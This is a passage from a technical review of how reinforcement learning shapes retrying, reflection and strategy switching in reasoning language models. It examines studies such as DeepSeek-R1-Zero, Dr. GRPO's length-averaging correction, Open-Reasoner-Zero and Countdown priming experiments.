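Zhao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning did better on unfamiliar sizes mainly because it improved the model's decisions about when to stop and when to retry. Their own formula suggests that better answers played a larger role than this. At 3×9 the reflective SFT model solved none of the 100 problems, and since it almost never rejected an answer, its first answers must have been nearly all wrong. Better decisions could not have helped, because retrying works only if a later attempt has some chance of being right.

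Better individual attempts also explain most of the gap between the SFT model and the reinforcement learning model on the 3×7 problems. The SFT model scored 4%, so about 4% of its first answers were right. Even if it had rejected 80% of its wrong answers and kept 95% of its right ones, the formula gives a score of about 17%, far short of the 72% that reinforcement learning reached.

Deciding when to retry matters more at 3×6, where about half of the SFT model's first answers were right. Rejecting half of the wrong ones would have raised its accuracy from 49% to about 66%. So reinforcement learning seems to have improved both the attempts themselves and the decisions about when to retry, and how much of the gain came from retrying depends on how hard the problem is.

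The formula behind these estimates treats every retry as an independent attempt with the same chance of success. Its predictions came close to the observed accuracies, which supports that assumption for this task. The assumption would fail where problems of the same type differ in difficulty. If a model solves half of its problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, its average accuracy is 50%, but one independent retry after a wrong answer succeeds only 18% of the time, because most wrong answers come from the harder half. Multiplication problems of one size probably differ much less in difficulty than that.

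The formula also does not account for switching strategy. It does not distinguish a model that repeats the same column method from one that breaks the numbers up differently if their attempts succeed equally often. The experiment therefore provides evidence about whether a model tries again, but little about whether it changes its approach.

In practice, a retry can be better or worse than a fresh draw because the failed attempt stays in the text. Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, work out when keeping it helps. Under their assumptions, the language model reviews a failed solution, marks one step as wrong and becomes less likely to repeat that step. If it often finds the earliest wrong step, it rules out everything that followed from it, and the number of attempts needed grows only polynomially with the length of the solution, whereas it can grow exponentially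 with independent attempts.

The advantage disappears if the model finds only late errors. In long multiplication, a wrong digit in an early partial product makes every later sum wrong, so redoing the final addition cannot help. Wolf and colleagues prove that when a model marks errors only in the second half of a solution, its chance of choosing the right first step can stay unchanged through exponentially many failures. They also observed reasoning models returning to steps they had already rejected, and they link many failed solutions to these loops.

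Two measurement choices also matter. Zhao and colleagues identified decisions to retry by searching for phrases such as "Let me recompute" followed by a new attempt, which misses retries that don't begin with such a phrase. They also excluded rollouts longer than 8,192 tokens from the calibration, so a model that kept rejecting answers until it ran out of tokens would look better in the calibration than in use.

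### Do equal weights lead to better decisions?

Zhao and colleagues propose a theory of why reinforcement learning would improve decisions when imitation does not. They call GRPO's equal weighting of answers and decisions "balanced attribution" and contrast it with the KL penalty. This penalty is a common addition to the training objective that discourages the policy from moving far from a reference model, usually the one training started from. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) write in *A Comedy of Estimators* that the penalty's purposes include keeping the model's language from drifting and stopping the model from forgetting earlier skills.

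KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. With the penalty, training maximises the average over rollouts of

R − β · Σₜ log [ π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ | sₜ) ]

where R is the final reward, π_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. If a token had probability 0.2 under the reference model and has 0.3 now, it adds log 1.5, or about 0.41, to the sum. Tokens that have become less likely subtract from the sum, but its average over rollouts is never negative.

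A 300-token answer contributes 300 terms to this sum, while a decision to stop or continue, which the theory treats as a single token, contributes one. Zhao and colleagues argue that the penalty therefore constrains the sampling part but leaves the decision part free to follow the reward. They liken imitation to a KL penalty with no reward to balance it, which would explain why reflective SFT teaches a model to write like someone who checks their work but not when to reject an answer.

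The argument has a gap. The reward term, like the penalty, has a component for each token, so it also acts on 300 answer tokens for every decision token. Equal weight means that each token gets the same multiplier, which does not make the total effects on the answer and the decision equal.

A numerical example in the study's appendix makes this hard to see. In the example, which covers one rollout, the penalty's pull is 0.186 on the answer parameter and 0.079 on the decision to try again. The calculation multiplies the penalty for each answer by eight because the answer has eight tokens. But the example's probabilities are already for whole answers, and the log ratio of a whole answer is the sum of its tokens' log ratios. Without the extra factor, the pull is about 0.003 on the answer parameter and about 0.021 on the decision, which reverses the order.

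Where the penalty enters the calculation also matters. The theory subtracts it from the reward, as PPO often does in training on human preferences. Trying again then adds the penalty for the whole next attempt, while stopping avoids it. The study's equations include this future penalty, which makes retrying less attractive, much as the deduction for each token does in the worked example.

The experiment added the penalty directly to the loss, as is usual with GRPO, and gave it a small weight of 0.001. Shah and colleagues show that when the penalty is applied this way, its gradient at each token depends only on how far that token's own probability has moved, so it treats a decision token like any other. Models can also learn from final results without the penalty. *DAPO* dropped it and still raised a 32-billion-parameter model from near 0 to 50% on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems.

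SFT and reinforcement learning both give every token the same weight. They differ mainly in that reinforcement learning compares the results of the model's own choices. In the case with 32% accuracy, a fresh start after a wrong answer has an expected reward of 0.32, while stopping gets 0. After a right answer, stopping gets 1 and a fresh start still has an expected reward of 0.32. The reward therefore favours retrying after a wrong answer and stopping after a right one, and the model can learn to do both if it can tell right answers from wrong ones. SFT raises the probability of whatever the example text does next, but it never lowers the probability of a bad stop that the model itself would have made.

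Zhao and colleagues also leave out clipping, the limit on how far one round of training can usefully move a token's probability, reasoning that it treats both parts of the policy alike. *DAPO* shows that clipping restricts rare tokens more than common ones. With the usual limit of 1.2 times the old probability, a token at 0.01 has an incentive to rise only to 0.012 in one round, while a token at 0.9 has no effective limit. A phrase that opens a retry would therefore need about 22 rounds to go from 1% to 50%. The multiplication run had about 78 rounds, so clipping would slow the growth of retrying when it starts out rare, but would not prevent it.

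### Reflection that leaves the answer unchanged

Imitation can produce a lot of reflective text that corrects little. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems, with 3,427 rollouts from each model. They used another language model to find every point where a rollout stated a possible final answer, and counted everything after the first one as reflection. More than 90% of reflections did not change the answer, and in most cases fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection used between 17% and 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

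The 2% figure makes correction look rarer than it is, because most first answers were already right and every restatement of an answer counted as another reflection. A better measure is the share of wrong first answers that reflection corrected. On MATH500, a relatively easy set, DeepSeek-R1-0528, a large model trained with reinforcement learning, went from 95.2% on its first answers to 98.4% on its final ones, correcting a net two thirds or so of its errors. On AIME 2024 it went only from 89.6% to 90.0%, a net correction of about 4% of its errors. Some of these apparent corrections may come from the method. Human checkers judged about 6% of the extracted answers to be mistaken, and an intermediate value taken for a first answer would look like an error that the model later fixed.

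Kang and colleagues then tested whether models can learn to correct their answers by imitation. For each of 6,000 problems, they collected one rollout that corrected a wrong answer and one that only confirmed a right answer. They trained two models on mixtures of these rollouts, with the share of corrections ranging from 0% to 100%. The chance that a model followed a wrong answer directly with a right one stayed between 3.6% and 5.9%, with no upward trend as the share of corrections grew.

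In a further test, Kang and colleagues cut rollouts short after the first, second or later statement of the answer, keeping the total amount of training text the same. Models trained on rollouts with six statements scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on rollouts with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and later corrections for 0.3. They suggest that reflective texts show several ways to solve a problem, which helps a model get it right the first time.

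Zhao and colleagues cite the flat correction rate as evidence that imitation does not train decisions. The lack of any trend supports this claim, but the low level does not, because a correction requires the model both to reject a wrong answer and to succeed on the next attempt. A model that rejects half of its wrong answers, as the reinforcement-learning model in the multiplication study does, would have a correction rate of only 5% if it succeeded on 10% of its retries.

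Wolf and colleagues prove that a model that imitates the transcripts of an effective search closely enough will succeed nearly as often as the search itself. Their guarantee covers only new problems of the same kind as those in training, so it is compatible with the multiplication results, in which reflective SFT did well up to 3×5 and failed on longer numbers.

### Where the two studies disagree

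Kang and colleagues also compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. In the 7-billion-parameter model, better first answers added 7.7 percentage points and reflection added 0.1. In the 32-billion-parameter model, they added 4.6 and 0.3. On this evidence, training on final results mainly produced better first tries. The multiplication figures partly support this too, so the findings conflict most sharply with Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that decisions were the main source of the improvement.

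The models had different training before reinforcement learning. Both of Kang and colleagues' models had already learned to imitate long reasoning texts full of reflection, so reinforcement learning may have had less to add. A model can also get better at correcting its errors even if the gain from reflection barely changes. If 60% of first answers are right and reflection adds 3 percentage points, it corrects 7.5% of the errors. If first answers then improve to 67.7% right and reflection adds 3.1 points, it corrects 9.6%.

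*First Try Matters* counts everything a model writes before its first answer as the first try, even if the model abandons three approaches along the way. On AIME problems, most models wrote roughly 6,000 to 14,000 tokens before their first answer, enough for many retries and strategy switches that the comparison does not measure. If reinforcement learning made those more effective, the gain would appear as better first answers.

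d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked inside the reasoning for such switches. They trained Qwen and Llama models with GRPO on mathematics problems, crossword clues or sliding-block puzzles, and saved copies during training. They then had GPT-4o judge whether each rollout dropped one strategy for another. Across more than a million rollouts it found a switch in about 6%, and switches did not become more common as training went on. Because the judging began with a search for cue words, it may have missed some unannounced switches.

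In mathematics, their 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model switched in 2.65% of its rollouts. Those rollouts were right 14% of the time, compared with 33% for the rest. As the worked example showed, a gap like this can arise even when switching helps. How rarely the model switches matters more for training, because rewarding only final success can do little to strengthen a choice the model seldom makes.

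This model would often have benefited from a second attempt. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro prompted it to reconsider and answer again, its accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second pass corrected about 23% of the wrong answers but also made about 23% of the right ones wrong. At those rates, a second pass raises accuracy only if the model is initially right less than about half the time.

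## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: growing reflection and the effect of length weighting

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek presented in January 2025, is the best-known case of reflection growing when only final success is rewarded. During training, its answers became longer and more accurate, and they used phrases such as "wait" more often. Researchers still disagree about how much of this growth reflects useful retrying and how much comes from a detail of the loss, the quantity that training minimises.

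### What DeepSeek trained and what it saw

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), published in *Nature* with a long supplement, describes how the company trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had only been pretrained. Human-written solutions often leave out reflection and checking, and imitating them might hold the model back, so the company skipped supervised fine-tuning and went straight to GRPO with rewards computed by fixed rules. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), one rule checked the result by matching the answer or running the code, another checked that the text followed the required format, and neither scored the reasoning itself.

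DeepSeek-AI reports that accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. On MATH, accuracy on the easier problems reached 90–95% early and stayed there, while accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90% over about 10,000 training steps.

To track reflection, three experts at DeepSeek listed ten words, including "wait", "mistake", "retry" and "verify". The count of these words rose five- to sevenfold. The word "wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

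DeepSeek also reported an "aha moment", which *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) explains as the model becoming able to reconsider text it has already written. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro quote the typical cue as "Wait... let's re-evaluate step-by-step". The model's answers were also hard to read and mixed languages, mainly English and Chinese, so DeepSeek added stages of supervised fine-tuning for that model's successor, DeepSeek-R1 (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

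The word counts need some care. The list also contains "but", "however" and "check", which turn up in any long solution. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, ran both the base model and R1-Zero on 500 MATH questions and measured the average length of the answers in characters:

| Answers | Base model | R1-Zero | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0 times |
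| Incorrect | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9 times |

If the text in which DeepSeek counted reflective words grew by about the same factor as the count, the model wrote more text without using those words more often per page. Length is a weaker explanation for the late appearance of "wait", because a word that is almost absent from short answers does not suddenly appear in long ones just because they are longer.

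### Why DeepSeek did not score the steps

DeepSeek also tried process reward models (PRMs) and gave them up. It cited the drawbacks described earlier, that labels are unreliable or costly and that the policy exploits the scorer's errors. It also found it hard to define a step in general reasoning. Retraining the scorer takes extra resources and complicates the pipeline. DeepSeek found PRMs useful for ranking finished answers, but judged their benefit in large-scale training too small to justify the extra computation. It added that its failure does not mean the approach can't work.

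The paper's argument against using a critic is more relevant to retrying. A model that reflects may later revise or contradict what it wrote first, so the final reward is harder to predict from a partial answer, especially as the model gets better at recovering from mistakes. In a test on MATH with a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at the usual λ of 0.95 and nearly as well at λ = 1.

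### Reflection before reinforcement learning

Liu and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning had created the reflective behaviour. They gave the 500 MATH questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had not yet had any reinforcement learning, and a fair number of its answers contained phrases such as "Aha" and "wait". In one, the model breaks off a calculation with Pascal's triangle, writes that it is overthinking and tries again. Nearly all the other base models they tested also reflected.

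Their method was stricter than DeepSeek's. They left "wait" and "try again" out of their keyword list because they produced too many false alarms, and counted an answer as reflective only if both the keyword search and GPT-4o-mini, a second language model, flagged it.

One possible source of these phrases is the pretraining data. DeepSeek-AI says that some web pages in that data held many answers written by OpenAI's models, though it did not add such text on purpose. It also trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a model released before OpenAI's first reasoning model. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the instruction-tuned version. Final rewards can therefore raise accuracy without examples from reasoning models in the pretraining data, although DeepSeek-AI did not count retries in this test.

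Reflection already appears in the base model, and Liu and colleagues found it more often in R1-Zero. Both findings are consistent with selection, which needs some existing retries to act on. The first is evidence against the stronger claim that the ability emerged from nothing during training.

### How dividing by length favours long failures

The second half of Liu and colleagues' argument offers an alternative to selection, because it explains longer answers without assuming that the extra text helps. In the form of GRPO they analyse, the loss is averaged over a rollout's tokens, so each token in a rollout with advantage A and length L receives A/L instead of A. If a failed rollout has an advantage of −0.77, each token receives −0.00077 when the rollout is 1,000 tokens long, but only −0.00019 when it is 4,000 tokens long. Among successes, shorter rollouts get a larger reward per token,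 so training favours shorter right answers and longer wrong ones.

A decision to stop or retry takes roughly one token, so its weight depends on the length of the rollout it leads to. Suppose an attempt has visibly failed. Stopping ends the rollout at length L with a reward of 0. Retrying doubles the length and succeeds with probability r. Let m be the group's mean reward. The table gives the average weight on each choice, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The length-averaged version is multiplied by L for comparison.

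| After a visible failure | Without length averaging | With length averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | −m | −m |
| Retry | r − m | (r − m)/2 |
| Push towards retrying (retry minus stop) | r | (r + m)/2 |

Without length averaging, m cancels, as a baseline should, and a retry that never works gets no push. With length averaging, m no longer cancels, because choosing to retry also halves the penalty for failing, so a retry that never works gets a push of m/2. Length averaging therefore favours retries too much when r is below m and too little when r is above m.

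If the retry makes the rollout k times as long, the push is r/k + m(1 − 1/k). For a retry that has no chance of succeeding, the push rises towards m as the rollout gets longer, so the bias favors any text that prolongs a failing rollout, whatever it contains.

The effect on the choice between approaches is worse than the effect on length. Taking the numbers of the worked example, where repeating works 10% of the time and switching 40%, and letting either kind of retry double the length, the slopes become:

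| After a failure | Start, no averaging | Start, length averaging | Later, no averaging | Later, length averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | −0.0294 | −0.0440 | −0.0399 | −0.0518 |
| Repeat | +0.0063 | +0.0251 | −0.0189 | +0.0042 |
| Switch | +0.0231 | +0.0189 | +0.0588 | +0.0476 |

At the start, the length-averaged update encourages repeating four times as strongly as the unbiased update does, and more strongly than it encourages switching. At the later stage, it still encourages repeating, although the unbiased update has begun to discourage it. A model trained with length averaging would retry more but would be slower to learn which retries are worth making.

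The bias has no effect when every attempt in the group fails, since m and all the advantages are then 0. Its effect on hopeless retries is strongest on tasks that the model solves about half the time, because the push of m/2 grows with the success rate but acts only on the rollouts that fail.

For length weighting to lengthen failed rollouts and shorten successful ones, the model also needs some sign of failure, so that it writes differently after a mistake than after a correct step. Suppose the model cannot tell whether its answer is right and sometimes adds a second check that changes nothing. Long and short rollouts then have the same average reward, so their advantages average to zero, and dividing by a larger length makes no difference on average.

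### What the corrected loss changed

Liu and colleagues' correction, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, instead of by each rollout's length. It also drops the division by the group's standard deviation, because that division gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always or almost never solves.

"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training: A Critical Perspective" compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO, its corrected version, by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, on MATH questions with a plain outcome reward. Under both losses, answers grew longer while the reward was rising. When the reward levelled off, answers kept growing under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. On the test problems, Dr. GRPO made wrong answers much shorter without a loss of accuracy. The results were similar for a version of Llama-3.2-3B with extra mathematical pretraining. Its accuracy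 and answer length rose together under GRPO, which could be mistaken for emerging reflection, but Dr. GRPO removed much of the growth in length.

Models still learn with the correction. After 27 hours of training with Dr. GRPO on eight A100 processors, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51.4% on five sets of mathematics problems, up from 38.2% for its base model with the best prompt format. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) used the corrected loss to recheck a comparison between training only on right answers and training only on wrong answers. Accuracy followed the same pattern as with standard GRPO, so length weighting had not caused the pattern.

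The main experiment changed both the division by length and the division by the standard deviation, so it does not separate their effects. The division by length is the likelier cause of the long failures, because the calculation above predicts them from that alone. Another limitation is that the models were far smaller than R1-Zero.

It is also uncertain how much the bias affected R1-Zero itself. The supplement to the *Nature* paper gives the GRPO objective with one probability ratio for each whole answer and no division by length. Published formulas often simplify the code, so the bias may still have been present, but it can't be inferred from DeepSeek's own description.

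### Open-Reasoner-Zero: the same growth with a critic

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, repeated the experiment with PPO. They trained Qwen2.5 base models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on tens of thousands of problems, mostly mathematical, and rewarded only final answers that matched the reference. They used no format reward or KL penalty, and set both γ and λ to 1. The largest model used about a tenth of the training steps of a model that DeepSeek had trained from the same base, and reached 48.1% on AIME 2024, compared with 47.0% for DeepSeek's model. When they set λ to 0.95, the reward rose far more slowly and the length of the answers collapsed.

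As in R1-Zero, accuracy and answer length rose together. Hu and colleagues looked for reflection by searching the answers for the words "wait", "recheck", "retry", "alternatively" and "however". Correct answers containing at least one of these words were longer than the average answer throughout training, and both lengths grew. This is weak evidence that reflection helped, because a longer answer has more chances to contain any given word.

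Using a different algorithm, PPO, does not by itself rule out length weighting as a cause. Liu and colleagues checked the code of five open PPO implementations, including Open-Reasoner-Zero, and found that all of them divide the loss by the length of the answer, although the PPO formula does not.

The critic still changes the push towards retrying from (r + m)/2 to (r + V)/2, because the baseline is its forecast after the failure, V, instead of the group mean, m. In the worked example V starts at 0.07 and m at 0.349, so a retry with no chance of success would get a push of 0.035 with an accurate critic and about 0.17 with the group mean. If no retry ever worked, an accurate critic would forecast 0 and the bias would vanish. Length weighting is therefore a less likely explanation for the longer answers of Open-Reasoner-Zero than for those of a GRPO run, provided that Open-Reasoner-Zero's critic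 forecast well.

The study's evidence on the critic concerns repetitive text, the extreme case of a retry that leads nowhere. In one example, the model works out an expected value of 1352/51 and then repeats the fraction until the text ends. The critic gave lower forecasts to text with such loops. Hu and colleagues also compared the advantages PPO gave to all tokens after the start of a loop with those GRPO would have given them. PPO's were more negative for most of the training run. The researchers argue that GRPO, which has no critic, can reinforce loops and eventually collapse.

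A low forecast does not by itself explain this difference, because once the text is looping, a lower V makes the advantage, R − V, higher. The penalty for a loop should fall mainly on the tokens that begin it, while the forecast is still high. The rest of the difference may arise because GRPO gives no signal when all attempts at a question fail, whereas PPO still gives a negative one. The comparison also used the advantages GRPO would have assigned to PPO's text, so it does not show what a model trained with GRPO would have learned.

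DeepSeek-AI first tried this training on models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, which tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew and made no real progress on AIME. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which trained a range of open base models on 8,000 examples, notes that unstable runs can fill answers with repeated text up to the length limit. It tracked how many answers hit the limit and the length of the answers that did not, and concluded that for most models the growth was meaningful. This rules out endless loops as the main cause of longer answers in those models, but a few extra fruitless retries could still contribute.

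### Do changes of approach raise accuracy?

Liu and colleagues tested whether R1-Zero's answers were more accurate when it reflected. They selected questions for which at least one of eight answers contained reflection, drew 100 new answers to each, and compared those with and without reflection. For nearly half of the questions, the reflective answers were no more accurate. Comparing answers to the same question controls for difficulty, but not for the bias in the worked example, where retries looked bad because they followed failures.

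The largest later test, by d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro in January 2026, has the same difficulty. Across all three tasks, their 1.5-billion-parameter model was right in 2.6% of the rollouts where it changed approach and 16.4% of those where it didn't. Much of this gap comes from the mix of tasks, because the model switched most often on sliding-block puzzles, which it almost never solved. When they compared rollouts on the same mathematics problem, those with a switch were about 8 percentage points less accurate. The same comparison for crosswords showed no clear difference.

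In the fifth of the mathematics rollouts where the model was least certain of its next tokens, the raw gap was 7 points, compared with 23 in the rest, and after adjusting for the problem it was too small to distinguish from chance. Asking the model to reconsider raised its accuracy in mathematics overall, and helped more in these uncertain cases. So a second attempt can help most where the model's spontaneous switches show no reliable benefit.

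This is good evidence that small, lightly trained models do not switch strategies well on their own. It is weaker evidence about R1-Zero. The 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained for at most 1,000 steps, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 31% to 35%. In R1-Zero's answers, "wait" was still rare at step 4,000.

The study also tested the finished DeepSeek-R1 and again found lower accuracy in responses with a switch (20%) than in those without one (54%). But DeepSeek-AI reports 97.3% for that model on the same set of problems, so something in the test, perhaps a length limit, greatly reduced its accuracy. The study also gives conflicting figures for how often DeepSeek-R1 switches, about 5% in one analysis and at most 0.25% in another.

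DeepSeek's results show that a model that retries within an answer still fails some problems it can solve by starting over. DeepSeek-R1 solves 79.8% of AIME 2024 problems in a single answer and 86.7% if it writes 64 separate answers and takes the most common result. DeepSeek-AI says the model sometimes gets trapped in a wrong line of reasoning.

### How much of the growth is selection

Selection best explains the growth in response length that accompanied rising rewards. The growth also occurred under the corrected loss, which does not reduce the penalty for long wrong answers. R1-Zero's correct answers became about eight times longer, even though length averaging favors shorter correct answers. Part of that increase is simply because R1-Zero solves harder problems than its base model, and those need longer solutions. Consistent with this, DeepSeek-R1 uses fewer than 7,000 tokens of reasoning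 on easy competition problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest.

Selecting for longer reasoning is not quite the same as selecting for retries, because the extra text may also contain smaller steps, checks or a second method. Kang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mainly improved the first answer, which suggests that recoveries after a stated answer contributed little to the gain. However, their method could not count approaches that the model abandoned before stating an answer.

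The growth that continued after the reward had levelled off, and much of the excess length of wrong answers, look like an artefact of the loss. In the small models that Liu and colleagues tested, removing the two divisions removed most of this growth without reducing accuracy. How much the loss contributed in R1-Zero is unknown, because measuring it would take a second full-scale training run with only the length weighting changed. Other developers have since applied reinforcement learning without prior fine-tuning to larger models, including one with a trillion parameters in *Ring-Zero* (2026).

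## Countdown and a symbol-rewriting task: where the alternative strategies come from

A reward for the final result can strengthen a second approach only if the model sometimes tries one. *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025) argues that GRPO training can make solvable problems easier but does not raise the model's upper limit, because the model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails. Any new approach must then come from pretraining, from examples the model imitates before reinforcement learning, or from pieces that reinforcement learning itself joins together. Researchers have used two small artificial tasks to find out which.

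### Countdown

In Countdown, a player combines given numbers with the four arithmetic operations to reach a target, using each number exactly once. Suppose the numbers are 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target is 32. A solver might first notice that 25 + 3 + 4 = 32, but this leaves the 30 unused. The solver then drops this attempt and works backwards from the target. Since 32 = 8 × 4, the other three numbers have to make 8, and 30 − 25 + 3 = 8, so the answer is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

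In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two base models of the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on this game. Both had the same 250 steps of PPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a bonus of 0.1 for the right format. They started with similarly low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

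To explain the gap, the researchers had another language model count how often the answers showed four habits, all of which appear in the solution above. Noticing the unused 30 is verification, and giving up the first sum is backtracking. Reasoning from 32 to 8 × 4 is backward chaining, and setting out to make 8 is subgoal setting. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen did all four far more often than Llama. As Qwen improved during training, it verified and backtracked more. Size alone did not produce the habits, since the much larger Llama-3.1-70B still backtracked little.

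### Priming with wrong answers

Qwen and Llama differ in many ways, so comparing them cannot establish that the habits caused the gap. To test this, Gandhi's team had Claude-3.5-Sonnet write solutions to 1,000 Countdown puzzles using prescribed habits, fine-tuned Llama on them, and then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama now matched or exceeded Qwen, as long as the examples included backtracking. In two control sets, the reasoning was either empty or a string of placeholder tokens as long as the real solutions. Llama stayed at about 30–35% with both, so extra length alone did not help.

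Another set contained only solutions with wrong answers, and Llama did as well after priming on these as after priming on correct ones. This fits the worked example. Priming only had to make the model use the habits often enough, because reinforcement learning then tests on the model's own attempts whether they help.

When the examples contained all four habits, training increased backtracking and verification and reduced backward chaining and subgoal setting. But backward chaining persisted when the examples paired it only with backtracking, and so did subgoal setting. This may be because training's effect on a habit depends on the alternatives the model has at the same point, as it does in the worked example.

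The priming examples came from Countdown itself, so Gandhi and colleagues also tried a more general source. Verification and backtracking were rare in their sample of 200,000 documents from mathematical web text. They then built two sets of 8.3 million tokens from such text, one rich in the four habits and one with few of them, and had the same language model rewrite both into a common format. Llama learned Countdown about as well as Qwen after further pretraining on the first set, but improved little after the second. This is good evidence that the habits caused the difference for this model and this game, but not that every model needs all four or that the same ones matter in programming.

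Late in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "which is too high" and just tried one expression after another until one worked, so a search for cue words would miss those retries.

### Models taught to search and models taught the answer

Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, controlled the starting habits more tightly by training two 17-million-parameter models from scratch. One model imitated the record of a depth-first search, which follows one of a puzzle's possible paths (1,152 for a puzzle with four numbers) to its end, then returns to an earlier choice and tries the next option. The other imitated only the correct path from each solved puzzle. Both then trained with GRPO on puzzles they had already seen.

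The model taught to search improved at every answer length. With 4,096 tokens it solved nearly 70% of 200 new puzzles, although the search it had imitated solved only 57% of the puzzles in the training data. The puzzles it solved within a given number of wrong turns also overlapped less with those the depth-first search solved. Rewarding only the final result let the model find a better order for trying things than the one it had learned by imitation.

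The model that was taught direct solutions improved mainly in first-attempt accuracy, which reached about 42%. Before GRPO, it could already solve the puzzles that account for this gain if it drew up to 64 samples. After GRPO, its samples were so similar that drawing more helped little. It had never learned to write a second path after a wrong one, so the reward had no retries to reinforce.

Still, after GRPO the search model was only about as accurate as the direct model had been before GRPO when it drew many separate samples. So on Countdown, retrying within an answer was no better than starting over, provided that something outside the model could pick the correct sample. On Sudoku, where the search goes deeper, the search model outperformed the direct model even before GRPO, with equal computation.

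*Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) proves a similar contrast for a simplified task, finding a path through a graph. Examples of shortest paths contain no backward steps, so a model that imitates them may not learn how to leave a dead end. Its search can then take exponentially long. During reinforcement learning, the model runs into dead ends itself and can learn from them to back out efficiently.

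### Why retries grow on some tasks and not on others

A model that already retries will not always learn to retry more. Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain why in *e3* with a simple probability calculation. Suppose each attempt fails with probability f, and the model makes up to k independent attempts and always recognises a right answer. It then fails overall with probability fᵏ. At f = 0.9, going from one attempt to ten raises the success rate from 10% to about 65%. A model that cannot check its answers can improve only by lowering f, so training should increase retries on tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding one.

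The team tested this by training Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown and on long multiplication. On Countdown, answers became longer and more accurate as the token limit rose from 512 to 2,048. On multiplication, where the model rarely checked its work, answer length fluctuated without a clear trend. Allowing the trained model 16 times as many tokens raised its accuracy by at most 2%. The researchers then fine-tuned the original model on multiplication solutions that checked their intermediate results, and repeated the reinforcement learning. This time, length and accuracy rose much as they had on Countdown.

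In the multiplication study by Zhao and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to reject about half of its wrong answers without such preparation. It may have checked its work more often to begin with. The Countdown result is harder to reconcile with Gandhi's, in which Llama-3.2-3B stalled on the same game. The two groups used different algorithms and token limits, but neither paper explains why the results differ.

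Setlur and colleagues also tested what failed rollouts contribute by comparing GRPO with a version that kept only the updates from successes. In that version, the number of attempts on Countdown and the length of the answers stopped growing, and accuracy was lower. On mathematics problems, the model came to check its work less often.

Their explanation is that the update from a failed rollout makes the token that ends the text less likely. If the model sometimes continues with "Wait" at that point, part of the lost probability goes to another check or another attempt. When these continuations succeed often enough, the reward makes them more likely. The length weighting that may have lengthened R1-Zero's answers is an unlikely cause here, because this version of GRPO did not average the loss separately within each rollout.

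A tight token limit can undo the effect, since a search that would have succeeded later then counts as a failure. After training on easy mathematics problems with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, a model did well at that length but gained nothing when the limit was raised from 8,000 to 32,000. A training limit of 8,000 worked best, while 16,000 made learning too noisy. On harder problems, though, even 8,000 tokens cut off long searches and taught the model to write short answers. The paper therefore proposes raising the difficulty and the limit together.

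### A task with known rules

On Countdown, training improved searches that a model already made in some form. It is harder to test whether training can also produce a missing strategy, because nobody can check everything a large model read in pretraining. Abdulsalam and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing a language with 20 letters. Each letter stands for one to three short strings, and no string belongs to two letters. For example, q can become nd, s can become iq, and a can become qs. Replacing a letter with one of its strings is called an expansion, and the reverse is a contraction.

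The researchers pretrained a 12-layer Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on random chains of single expansions and contractions. In the second stage, the model received an expanded word and had to contract it to the letter it came from. The word ndiq comes from a:

ndiq → qiq → qs → a

GRPO training used a reward of 1 if the text had the right form and ended on the right letter, and 0 otherwise. The reward did not depend on whether each rewrite followed the rules.

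Rollouts were limited to 256 tokens. On the easiest level, a solution that performs one contraction at a time fits within this limit. Each further level needs one more contraction, so from level 2 upwards the model needs shortcuts. These are either macro contractions, which perform successive steps at once (e.g. qiq → a), or parallel contractions, which perform separate steps at once (e.g. ndiq → qs). Pretraining contained neither kind. Reinforcement learning used levels 1 to 3, and the tests went up to level 5.

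| Level | Contractions beyond the limit | Problems the pretrained model solved in 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 of 16 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 of 16 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 of 16 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 of 16 |
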